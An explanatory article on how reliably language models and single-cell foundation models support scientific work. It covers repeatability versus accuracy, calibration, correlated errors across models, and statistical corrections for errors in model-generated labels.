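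Venugopal and colleagues explain the pattern with the example of PZT, a ceramic used in sensors. A model that has seen PZT as the answer to hundreds of questions about related topics can connect it to piezoelectricity (producing a voltage under pressure) without having seen that exact pair. A rare material lacks these connections. The model may also simply favour common answers, which would make it right more often when the correct answer is common. Checking how often the model wrongly answers "PZT" would help separate the two explanations.

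The same study looked at extreme values of the dielectric constant, which measures how much a material weakens an electric field inside it. Most compounds in the dataset have low values, but a few reach about 100. The researchers trained probes, which are small programs that predict the property from a language model's internal numbers. They then compared the probes' errors with those of the fine-tuned models' written answers. A ratio of 2 means the probe's error was twice that of the written answers.

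| Compounds included | Probe error divided by written-answer error |
|---|---|
| Within 0.5 standard deviations of the mean | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Within 1 standard deviation | About 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Within 2 standard deviations | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Within 3 standard deviations | 2.4 to 3.8 |

The ranges cover three models. For typical compounds, one probe was slightly better than the written answers, but all the probes fell behind the written answers as the set of compounds widened. Each row includes the compounds in the rows above it, so the probes must have done much worse on the extreme compounds alone than in these averages.

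A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain why the probes fail on unusually high dielectric constants. When the researchers cut their band gap data to the same amount as the dielectric data, the band gap probes still did about as well as the written answers. A laboratory that wants a very high dielectric constant, perhaps to build a smaller capacitor, would be searching where the probes fail. The written answers held up better, but the ratios don't show how accurate those answers were on the extreme compounds.

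### Cells measured in another laboratory

Biologists have studied changes of instrument and laboratory in more detail. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. The measurements also vary with the laboratory, technique and day, and these unwanted differences are called batch effects. Large batch effects can make a liver cell look more like a kidney cell from the same laboratory than like a liver cell from another.

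Single-cell foundation models, such as Geneformer and scGPT, work much like language models but treat genes as tokens, and they turn each cell into an embedding. Ideally, cells of the same type have similar embeddings wherever they were measured, while cells of different types have distinct ones. *Single-cell foundation models*, a 2025 review, describes the models as useful for removing batch effects because training on very diverse data teaches them to ignore technical noise.

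Tests without fine-tuning mostly contradict this. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) compared Geneformer and scGPT with three simpler methods on five datasets. Two of the methods, Harmony and scVI, are established tools that adjust to each new dataset. The third keeps only the 2,000 genes whose activity varies most between cells.

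One dataset combined pancreas cells from five sources. Both foundation models could merge experiments that used the same technique, but generally failed when the techniques differed. Harmony and scVI largely succeeded at merging the data. Batch effects explained a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data. The simple selection of genes got the best batch scores on every dataset, but this result depends on how the scores are calculated, and the method looked worse in plots of the pancreas data.

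scGPT did beat Harmony on one complex dataset and scVI on another, but its training data had included both datasets. Harmony and scVI had an advantage too, because they could adapt to each dataset and the foundation models couldn't. Kedzierska and colleagues consider the comparison realistic, since it reflects how biologists would use the tools.

Later work on more models gives a similar result. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* compared 13 foundation models with principal component analysis (PCA), a decades-old method that compresses the gene data into 50 numbers per cell. Six of its 13 datasets appeared after October 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on them. On stomach cells from four batches, PCA scored 0.65 out of 1 for grouping cells by type, and only one foundation model did better, with 0.68.

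In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) give an example of how the choice of data split can change which method looks best. Their scores run from 0 to 1 and give every cell type equal weight.

| Test | Simple method | TranscriptFormer | Geneformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells, random split within each tissue | 0.887 | 0.911 | Not tested |
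| Training on one mammal, testing on others | 0.679 | 0.515 | 0.639 |

TranscriptFormer, another foundation model, did better than simple methods on the random split but much worse when the test cells came from another species. The two rows use different datasets and slightly different simple methods, so the split may not explain the whole reversal.

### Training a model to ignore the laboratory

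An older idea in machine learning is to train for invariance, so that the model does equally well in every environment, such as every laboratory. One simple version adds a penalty for uneven errors. If $L_e$ is the model's average error on data from laboratory $e$, training minimises

$$\text{mean}(L_e) + \lambda \cdot \text{variance}(L_e)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one set of weights gives errors of 0.20 and 0.40 in two laboratories, while another gives 0.32 in both. Ordinary training prefers the first, because its mean is 0.30. With $\lambda$ at 3, the first scores 0.33 and the second 0.32, so training prefers the second. A clue that works in only one laboratory then becomes less attractive.

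Single-cell biology applies the same idea by fine-tuning models to account for batch. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* reports that fine-tuning improved scGPT's overall score for removing batch effects. Whether fine-tuned models beat simpler tools is less clear. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes one comparison in which batch-aware scGPT was among the three best methods and another in which Harmony typically beat several fine-tuned foundation models. None of the chemistry studies above trained a model this way.

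Some methods are designed to be unaffected by differences between instruments, instead of being trained to ignore them. Souza and Mehta's method replaces each gene's activity with its rank within the cell, so an instrument that doubles every reading leaves the ranks unchanged. But Geneformer also works from ranked genes and still retained strong batch effects. One likely reason is that measurement techniques differ in which genes they detect, which changes the ranks.

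Removing batch effects can also remove or distort real biological differences. Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, compared eight common methods and found that many introduced measurable artefacts. scVI, which did well in the pancreas test, was among those that often altered the data considerably. If one laboratory measured only healthy cells and another only diseased ones, no method could tell from the data alone which differences came from the disease and which from the laboratory. The remedy is for both laboratories to measure some of the same samples.

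## Is a repeatable answer a correct one?

Rerunning a language model can't reveal an error it makes every time, just as repeating a measurement on one instrument can't reveal that the instrument reads too high. Measuring the same samples in a second laboratory can expose the instrument's error.

### What repetition can detect

The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. The rest is systematic error. If a model's answers to a question have a systematic error $b$ and a standard deviation $s$, the typical error of the average of $n$ independent runs is

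$$E = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a crystal's band gap is 3.2 eV and a model's answers average 2.6 eV with a standard deviation of 0.2 eV. A single run has a typical error of 0.63 eV, and averaging 100 runs only reduces this to 0.60 eV. Someone who saw only the 0.2 eV spread could not tell that the answers are off by three times as much.

Majority voting has the same weakness, because it selects the most common answer whether or not it is right. If a model picks the right option in 30% of runs and one particular wrong option in 50%, a vote over many runs will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested this with two small models on 198 difficult science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. For both models, this happened most often in chemistry. Qwen's overall accuracy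 still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9%, because voting greatly raised the chance of a right answer on a few questions.

### Three models and one table of genes

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, compared repeatability with correctness on a task with a computable answer. She gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same table of gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes, and ran each prompt ten times. The reference answers came from DESeq2, a standard statistics program that estimates how much each gene's activity differs between two groups of samples and gives each gene an adjusted p-value. Among the genes with an adjusted p-value below 0.10, about 10% or fewer should be false positives.

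The scores below are Jaccard indices, the measure of shared entries introduced earlier.

| Task | Genes in the reference | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List genes at or below 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| List genes between 0.05 and 0.10 | 35 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Pick the best 20 of 127 borderline genes | 20 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the last task, each of the three models returned the same 20 genes in all ten runs, but their agreement with the reference ranged from none to complete.

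That contrast is less clear than it looks, because the reference and the prompt used different criteria. The reference ranked genes by adjusted p-value alone, while the prompt asked the models to also use the size of the difference in activity (the effect size). GPT-5.2's score of 0.14 means it shared 5 of 20 genes with the reference. Picking 20 of the 127 genes at random would match about 3 on average, and 5 or more about 18% of the time. But GPT-5.2 may have given more weight to effect size, as the prompt allowed.

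A second comparison supports this explanation. Riasat wrote two versions of the ranking prompt. She calls them semantically equivalent but acknowledges that their emphasis differs. One asked the model to rank genes by both effect size and p-value, and the other told it to rank mainly by effect size and use the p-value only to break ties. GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes across the two prompts, so it had probably been relying on effect size already. Gemini kept only 3. Riasat treats this as high sensitivity to wording, but a model that follows instructions should change its list when the criterion changes. A fairer test would compute a separate reference for each prompt.

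The second task in the table is better evidence, because its rule can be read only one way. GPT-5.2's scores are consistent with a list of 46 genes, 26 of them correct. Gemini found all 35 correct genes but probably returned all 127 borderline ones, since 35/127 matches its precision of 0.28. Repeated runs of these listing tasks typically gave identical output, so both models seem to have made the same mistakes each time on a task that a spreadsheet filter would do without error.

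Claude's results suggest a different problem. In another ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and it gave the same 20 for both versions of the prompt. It also listed genes in the first task, where none qualified. A model that never received the table, or couldn't read it, might behave this way. Riasat reports no check that would rule this out, such as asking each model for the value in a particular row. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well Claude analyses gene data. They do show that a model can give the same answer in ten runs even when there is a serious fault in the model or the set-up.

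The study used one dataset and one kind of analysis, and newer models have replaced the three it tested. Riasat also reports using a temperature of zero throughout, a setting that some recent models reject or ignore.

### When is spread a useful warning?

If repeated answers disagree, at least some of them are wrong, so a wide spread is a good reason to check. Whether a narrow spread is reassuring depends on the task. Venugopal and colleagues compared response entropy with accuracy in 25 models, using ten runs per question. In two tasks the models answered in words, completing facts from the materials literature or naming a compound's crystal system (one of seven symmetry classes). In the other two they gave a number, either the band gap or the dielectric constant.

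| Answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Wide spread, with 2–6% accuracy on facts and 13–39% on crystal systems | Spread fell by 25–99%, and accuracy rose to as much as 68% and 66% |
| Numbers | Narrow spread but large errors, such as 1.3 eV for GPT-4.1 and 2.2 eV for Llama-2-13B | Errors fell, while spread rose in some models and fell in others |

Venugopal and colleagues call the untuned models' numerical answers "confident hallucination". They conclude that high entropy can flag doubtful text answers for human review, but low entropy gives false reassurance about numerical ones.

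The warning may also fail for words after a model is fine-tuned. Zephyr-7B's entropy on the literature facts fell by 99%, so it gave nearly the same answer to each question every time. With an accuracy of 57%, it was consistently wrong on roughly four questions in ten.

For numerical answers, entropy and error sometimes moved in opposite directions. Fine-tuning cut Llama-3-70B's error on the dielectric constant from 10 or more to 2.1 but raised its entropy by 480%, partly because 3.2 and 3.20 count as different answers when entropy is calculated. In the paper's abstract, the emphasis is on fine-tuned models remaining inconsistent on numbers, while in the discussion it is on their remaining falsely confident. Both could be true, but of different models.

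The temperature of 0.1 probably narrowed the spread too. In the earlier example, where the most likely next digit had a probability of 50%, there is a 94% chance that all ten runs at this temperature would pick that digit. Temperature can't explain the whole difference between words and numbers, because both used the same one. But a laboratory that wants to use spread as a warning should sample at a higher temperature.

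Some errors repeat even at higher temperatures. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. The paper measures how well several warning signs separate wrong answers from right ones, using AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, one of these signs, the entropy of the answers' meanings, had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between runs and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The 0.46 follows largely from the definition, since answers that all agree have an entropy of zero.

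Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many or slightly more errors that they repeated consistently. Repeating a question would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. All of these models are now old.

Reasoning has a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Althoubi collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems in mathematics and other subjects, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model.

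Reasoning also reduced the models' errors. The average share of problems on which they got fewer than half of their answers right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. With reasoning on, agreement between runs still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.81 to 0.94).

Results on harder questions are less encouraging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement and correctness were only weakly correlated (0.20 to 0.59). The strongest model it tested was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed. Althoubi notes that the 48% is approximate because students ran the models separately and didn't record the exact versions.

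### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Another possible warning sign is the model's own confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the most common measure, expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

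$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

$n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 65% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is useless for finding mistakes. A model that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence has an error of zero, but it gives its wrong answers the same confidence as its right ones. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), also rewards higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. This model would score 0.19, while one that reported 100% for every right answer and 0% for every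 wrong one would score 0, the best possible. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) used the Brier score to test 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The excess was largest on hard tasks, while models were underconfident on the easiest ones.

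*Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GLM-4-32B gave its top confidence rating to 81.4% of questions about water science and engineering, and got 74.4% of those right. At the next level down, it got only 34.8% right, so the lower rating was a useful warning. But the model answered about a fifth of all the questions (25.6% of 81.4%) wrongly with top confidence, and the rating couldn't help to find those errors.

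### Testing confidence against known probabilities

These tests compare confidence with whether answers turned out to be right. They can't show what the confidence should have been in a single case. Suppose 30% of machines have a fault, and an alarm goes off for 80% of the faulty machines and 20% of the others. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. An estimate of 95% from a model is overconfident, even if the machine turns out to be faulty.

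In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) built simulations in which he could calculate the correct probabilities exactly, as in the alarm example. Each of the 520 scenarios had three possible states and some evidence about which was true. Dixon gave the evidence to two small GPT models and recorded the probabilities they assigned to three coded answers.

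Those probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. In Dixon's medical example, a model might give "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. Both mean that the patient is urgent, so the total is 60%, but this is still the probability that the model uses one of those phrases. To convert such figures into probabilities of the patient's actual state, Dixon fitted a correction on 240 scenarios, used others to choose settings and an error margin, and kept 100 for the final test.

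The entropy of a model's answer probabilities had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty before the correction (−0.001), but a correlation of 0.74 afterwards. An error margin designed to contain the correct probabilities 90% of the time did so in 94% of the test scenarios for one model and 90% for the other.

Dixon also measured each scenario five times. Variation between the repeats accounted for only 1.79% of the squared error in one model and 0.72% in the other, so averaging more runs would have barely reduced the error. He used deterministic settings, which partly explains the low figures. He points out that repetition can't reveal a mistake in how the researcher assigned phrases to states, because the same mistake recurs every time.

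The corrected estimates still partly depended on presentation. Paraphrasing left them within a preset margin in 93.8% and 100% of cases for the two models, but moving the evidence ahead of the definitions reduced these figures to 70.8% and 81.3%. The method also needs token probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide. It needs scenarios with known answers too, and obtaining those is usually the hardest part for a real scientific problem.

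### Checks that detect systematic error

Finding a systematic error requires information from outside the model, most directly a reference calculation or measurement. A laboratory could ask a model to predict the band gaps of 50 crystals, subtract the laboratory's own measurements from the predictions, and average the signed differences. If the predictions were 0.4 eV too low on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.6 eV, the standard error of the average would be 0.6/√50, or 0.08 eV, so chance could not plausibly explain the shortfall. The laboratory could add 0.4 eV to later predictions, but only for similar crystals, because the shortfall may differ for others.

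The reference values can also have a systematic error. Venugopal and colleagues used band gaps calculated with density functional theory, which models how electrons behave in a material. Standard forms of the theory usually underestimate band gaps, giving about 0.6 eV for silicon, for example, instead of the measured 1.1 eV. A model fine-tuned on such values could match the reference perfectly and still disagree with experiments.

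A second language model is a weaker reference. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B's errors were self-consistent, so a model from another family could expose many of them. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that confident errors often recurred across prompts and, in a small exploratory test, across providers.

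Input-domain checks are easier to run because they need only the data that the model received. The software tests whether every item in the answer came from the input and meets the stated conditions. The table shows what different checks would have caught in the gene study.

| Check | Invented gene names | Real genes outside the stated limits | Ranking by the wrong criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the prompt ten times | No | No | No |
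| Look up each name in the table | Yes | No | No |
| Look up each gene's adjusted p-value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeat the selection with ordinary code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the criterion is exact |

The last check uses code to do the whole task without a language model, and that code would have been the better choice for these lists. Where no such code exists, as when a model labels speeches, experts can label a random sample and compare their labels with the model's.

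Software can also check every answer against physical limits. A band gap can't be negative, a reaction can't yield more than 100% of the possible product, and a balanced equation must have the same atoms on both sides. A range check would probably have caught the absurd solubilities that GPT-5.6 Luna predicted in the chemistry tests described earlier. These checks catch only gross errors. A band gap of 2.6 eV for a crystal whose true value is 3.2 eV breaks no physical law, and only a measurement or a sufficiently accurate calculation would reveal the mistake.

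## Can models with equal benchmark scores replace one another?

Scientists often choose a language model by its benchmark score, which measures only how many answers were right. Two models that each score 80% may miss the same questions or completely different ones, and a research result can depend on which ones they miss. Switching to a model with a similar score, because it is cheaper or because a provider has withdrawn the old one, can therefore change the result.

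### How much can equally accurate models disagree?

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry). Pairs of models with more than 60% accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions.

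All the models used greedy decoding, so Yang and Wang attribute the disagreement to systematic differences between models. Rounding can still change some answers under greedy decoding, but in the school mathematics test described earlier it changed only 2.5% of them, far too few to explain the disagreement here.

Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree, because they can give different answers only when at least one of them is wrong. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the share of questions on which they disagree, $D$, can be no higher than

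$$D \le (1-a) + (1-b)$$

Two models with 70% accuracy can disagree on up to 60% of questions. At 96% accuracy the maximum is 8%, which they reach only if they never miss the same question. A pair that disagrees on 16% of questions must have an average accuracy of 92% or less. Yang and Wang's figures therefore can't describe the strongest models of late 2026 on a test that those models have nearly solved. The figures could still apply to research data, where models may be much less accurate, for example at deciding whether a politician's tweet is uncivil.

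### Shared mistakes

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these questions, although there is no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors.

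Shared mistakes make majority votes less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Averaging numerical answers has the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If $k$ forecasts each have a typical error $s$ and their errors have a correlation $r$, the typical error of their average is

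$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

Averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error by only 8%. It would reduce the error by 32% if the correlation were 0.2. Agreement between several models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between several people.

### Why accurate labels can give a wrong effect

Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patients to show how labelling errors affect a study's conclusion. About half of the patients take a new antibiotic, and the rest take a standard drug. An annotator reads each patient's record and labels whether it mentions an adverse reaction, such as a rash. A logistic regression then estimates the new drug's effect on the odds of a reaction, adjusting for time in hospital. The true effect is 1.0, so the new drug multiplies the odds by 2.7 (e¹).

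The simulation compares three annotators. The first flips 15% of the labels at random. The second misses 25% of the reactions to the new drug and 1% of those to the standard drug. The third misses 3% and 30%, respectively. The accuracies and effects below are the reported results, and the shares follow from the simulation's equations.

| Labels | Accuracy | Reactions, new drug | Reactions, standard drug | Difference (points) | Estimated effect |
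|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 19.7 | 1.0 |
| Random errors | 85.0% | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8 | 0.62 |
| Misses reactions to the new drug | 93.6% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 7.5 | 0.37 |
| Misses reactions to the standard drug | 93.8% | 48.5% | 21.2% | 27.3 | 1.43 |

Random errors don't cancel out here, because flipping 15% of the labels at random moves both groups' rates towards 50% and shrinks the difference between them to 70% of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.15). Such errors can make the safer drug look more dangerous only by chance.

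The second and third annotators are more accurate, but their errors fall mostly in one group. One misses a quarter of the reactions to the new drug, which removes more than half of the difference between the drugs. The other misses reactions to the standard drug, which makes the new drug look worse by comparison. Their accuracies of 93.6% and 93.8% give no reason to expect that the estimated odds ratio would be 1.4 with one annotator's labels and 4.2 with the other's.

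*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias if its errors depend on the variables under study. For a simple difference between two groups of equal size, however, the bias is limited. In the worst case, all the errors fall in one group and go in the same direction. They then make up 10% of that group's labels and shift the difference by 10 percentage points, which is still half of the true difference in the simulation.

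### Two published studies with new labels

Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight open-weight models, keeping the rest of each analysis the same. The smallest models had 7 billion parameters, and the largest was gpt-oss-120B.

The first study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US elementary schools. When trained raters scored the pupils' essays, the programme had an effect size of 0.44 on writing about social studies. With the models' scores, the effect ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B). The effect was positive and statistically significant with all eight models, so the choice of model didn't change the conclusion that the programme worked. But a school deciding whether the programme was worth its cost might decide differently at 0.19 than at 0.35.

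Noise in the scores could explain why every model gave a smaller effect than the human raters did. If the effect is in standard deviations, as is usual, and a model's scores are the human scores plus random noise, the effect shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the two sets of scores. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, so noise alone would reduce the human effect of 0.44 to 0.29 (0.44 × 0.65), but Gemma's actual figure was 0.35. The scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation, 0.73, but gave a smaller effect than Gemma's, so the model that agrees best with human raters doesn't always give the estimate closest to theirs.

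The second study examined economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. People recruited online had labelled whether each news item attributed events to Russian officials. In their labels, officials were more likely to be credited with good news than blamed for bad news, by about 0.24 on the study's scale. Two of the eight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, reproduced this result. Two others, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, gave the opposite result.

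Pairs of annotators in this study disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news items. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on 50%, the rate expected if both had answered a yes-or-no question by coin toss. This much disagreement suggests that the models interpreted the question differently, perhaps because the instructions didn't make clear what counts as attributing news to an official. The original labels may also contain errors, so the human result may not be correct.

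### Do newer models agree on research data?

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran a similar test with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, on three political science datasets with expert labels. The results depended heavily on the dataset.

In the first dataset, models labelled about 2,900 tweets by members of the US Congress as civil or uncivil. Six were compared: the five best set-ups of generative models and RoBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on the expert labels. At least one of the six was wrong on 46.1% of the tweets. The five generative set-ups also shared many errors. When at least one of a pair mislabelled a tweet, both did so 52% of the time on average, compared with 13% if their errors had been independent.

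Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used the labels to estimate whether Republicans' tweets were more uncivil than Democrats'. The expert labels gave a negative estimate, meaning that Republicans' tweets were less uncivil, and RoBERTa's labels gave nearly the same estimate. Labels from all ten set-ups of the generative models gave positive estimates, eight of them statistically significant, so switching between these models would not have revealed that the sign was wrong.

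The second dataset contained articles that might convey a political threat. GPT-5.5 closely matched the expert result when the prompt included worked examples, while some set-ups of Llama and Mistral overstated the effect. The third dataset contained campaign advertisements, which all the models labelled fairly accurately, and the choice of model made little difference. Equally capable models may therefore be interchangeable on a task with clear categories, but a general benchmark can't show whether a particular task has them.

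Model choice may also matter less when a model analyses existing data than when it labels text. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used models to reanalyse 180 published studies, and its findings held across Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1. Even if the three models had similar overall success rates, they may have succeeded on different studies.

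### LLM hacking

If different models and prompts give different results, a researcher can keep trying them until one gives the desired result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLM hacking" for any case where the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. The name comes from p-hacking, which means trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result.

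They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and gave them to 18 models, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

Deliberately manipulating results through the choice of model and prompt was easy. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show an effect, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed false effects in 69.7% of cases and hidden effects in 68.1%.

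Honest researchers face a smaller but still substantial risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. GPT-4o's labels showed an effect in 26% of the cases where none existed. Where there was an effect, they missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Baumann and colleagues weight the two kinds of case equally, which gives an overall risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels.

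These figures depend partly on the strict cut-off for statistical significance. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the model is counted as missing the effect, although the evidence is almost the same. The risk of a wrong conclusion approached 70% near the cut-off. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human result. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the effect's estimated size was off by 41% on average.

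High accuracy didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a set-up with an F1 score (a measure of labelling accuracy) of 93% still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed closely. The models are now old, and each could write only 20 tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. Current models probably make fewer errors, but newer models can still reverse a result, as the congressional tweets show.

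### Correcting the labels with a hand-checked sample

A researcher can correct for labelling errors by checking a random sample by hand. The previous section described subtracting a model's average error from its band gap predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method that also gives valid confidence intervals. Suppose a model labels $N$ items that nobody has checked and $n$ randomly chosen items that experts have also labelled. If $f$ is the model's label and $y$ is the expert's, the corrected mean is

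$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

The first term is the model's average over the unchecked items. The second is its average error in the hand-checked sample. The standard error combines the uncertainty in both:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } (f-y)}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of } f}{N}}$$

Suppose a political scientist wants to know what share of speeches blame poverty on the government. A model labels 10,000 speeches and marks 36% of them as blaming the government. Experts check another 400, chosen at random from the same archive. The model wrongly marks 32 of these and misses 8, so it overcounts by 24 speeches, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 36% gives a corrected share of 30%.

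| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 36% | 35.1% to 36.9% |
| 400 expert labels alone | 30% | 25.5% to 34.5% |
| Model's labels with correction | 30% | 26.8% to 33.2% |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The corrected interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty about the model's errors. With expert labels alone, the political scientist would need about 800 of them instead of 400 to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

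The savings vary. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 hand-labelled images with the correction and 449 without it. A test of gene activity in yeast needed 764 measurements instead of 900. These examples used machine-learning models other than language models, but the method makes no assumptions about how the predictions are made.

Many studies need a regression instead of a single average. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. In one of their simulations, labels with 90% accuracy gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method replaces each label with a corrected value:

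$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the model's label and other facts about the item. $R_i$ is 1 if an expert checked the item and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing it for checking. An unchecked item keeps its prediction.

If experts check 4% of the speeches at random, each checked speech represents 25. Suppose the prediction for one of them is 0.9 but the expert labels it 0. The corrected value is 0.9 − 0.9/0.04, or −21.6. This value offsets similar errors in the unchecked speeches, though it makes no sense as a label for one speech. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values.

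### What the correction costs and assumes

The sample must be random, with known probabilities. A researcher may check difficult speeches more often, provided that every speech has some chance of selection and the formula uses the right probability for each. The method fails if the researcher checks only the most recent or easiest speeches, or applies a correction from one archive to another, where the model may make different errors. A hosted model that changes halfway through the labelling is less of a problem, as long as the sample covers the whole archive.

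The researcher also can't use the same sample both to choose the prompt and to make the simple correction of a mean. A prompt that happens to do well on those 400 speeches will probably make more errors on the rest, so the correction would be too small. Design-based supervised learning avoids a similar problem by splitting the checked items into groups and predicting each group's labels from the other groups.

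The method also treats the expert's label as the truth. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address the common case where ordinary coders label the sample and an expert reviews only part of it. They apply the correction twice, first to the coders' labels using the expert's decisions, then to the model's labels using the corrected coders' labels. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's decisions, when the coders' labels were informative. The final estimate will still be wrong if the expert is consistently wrong.

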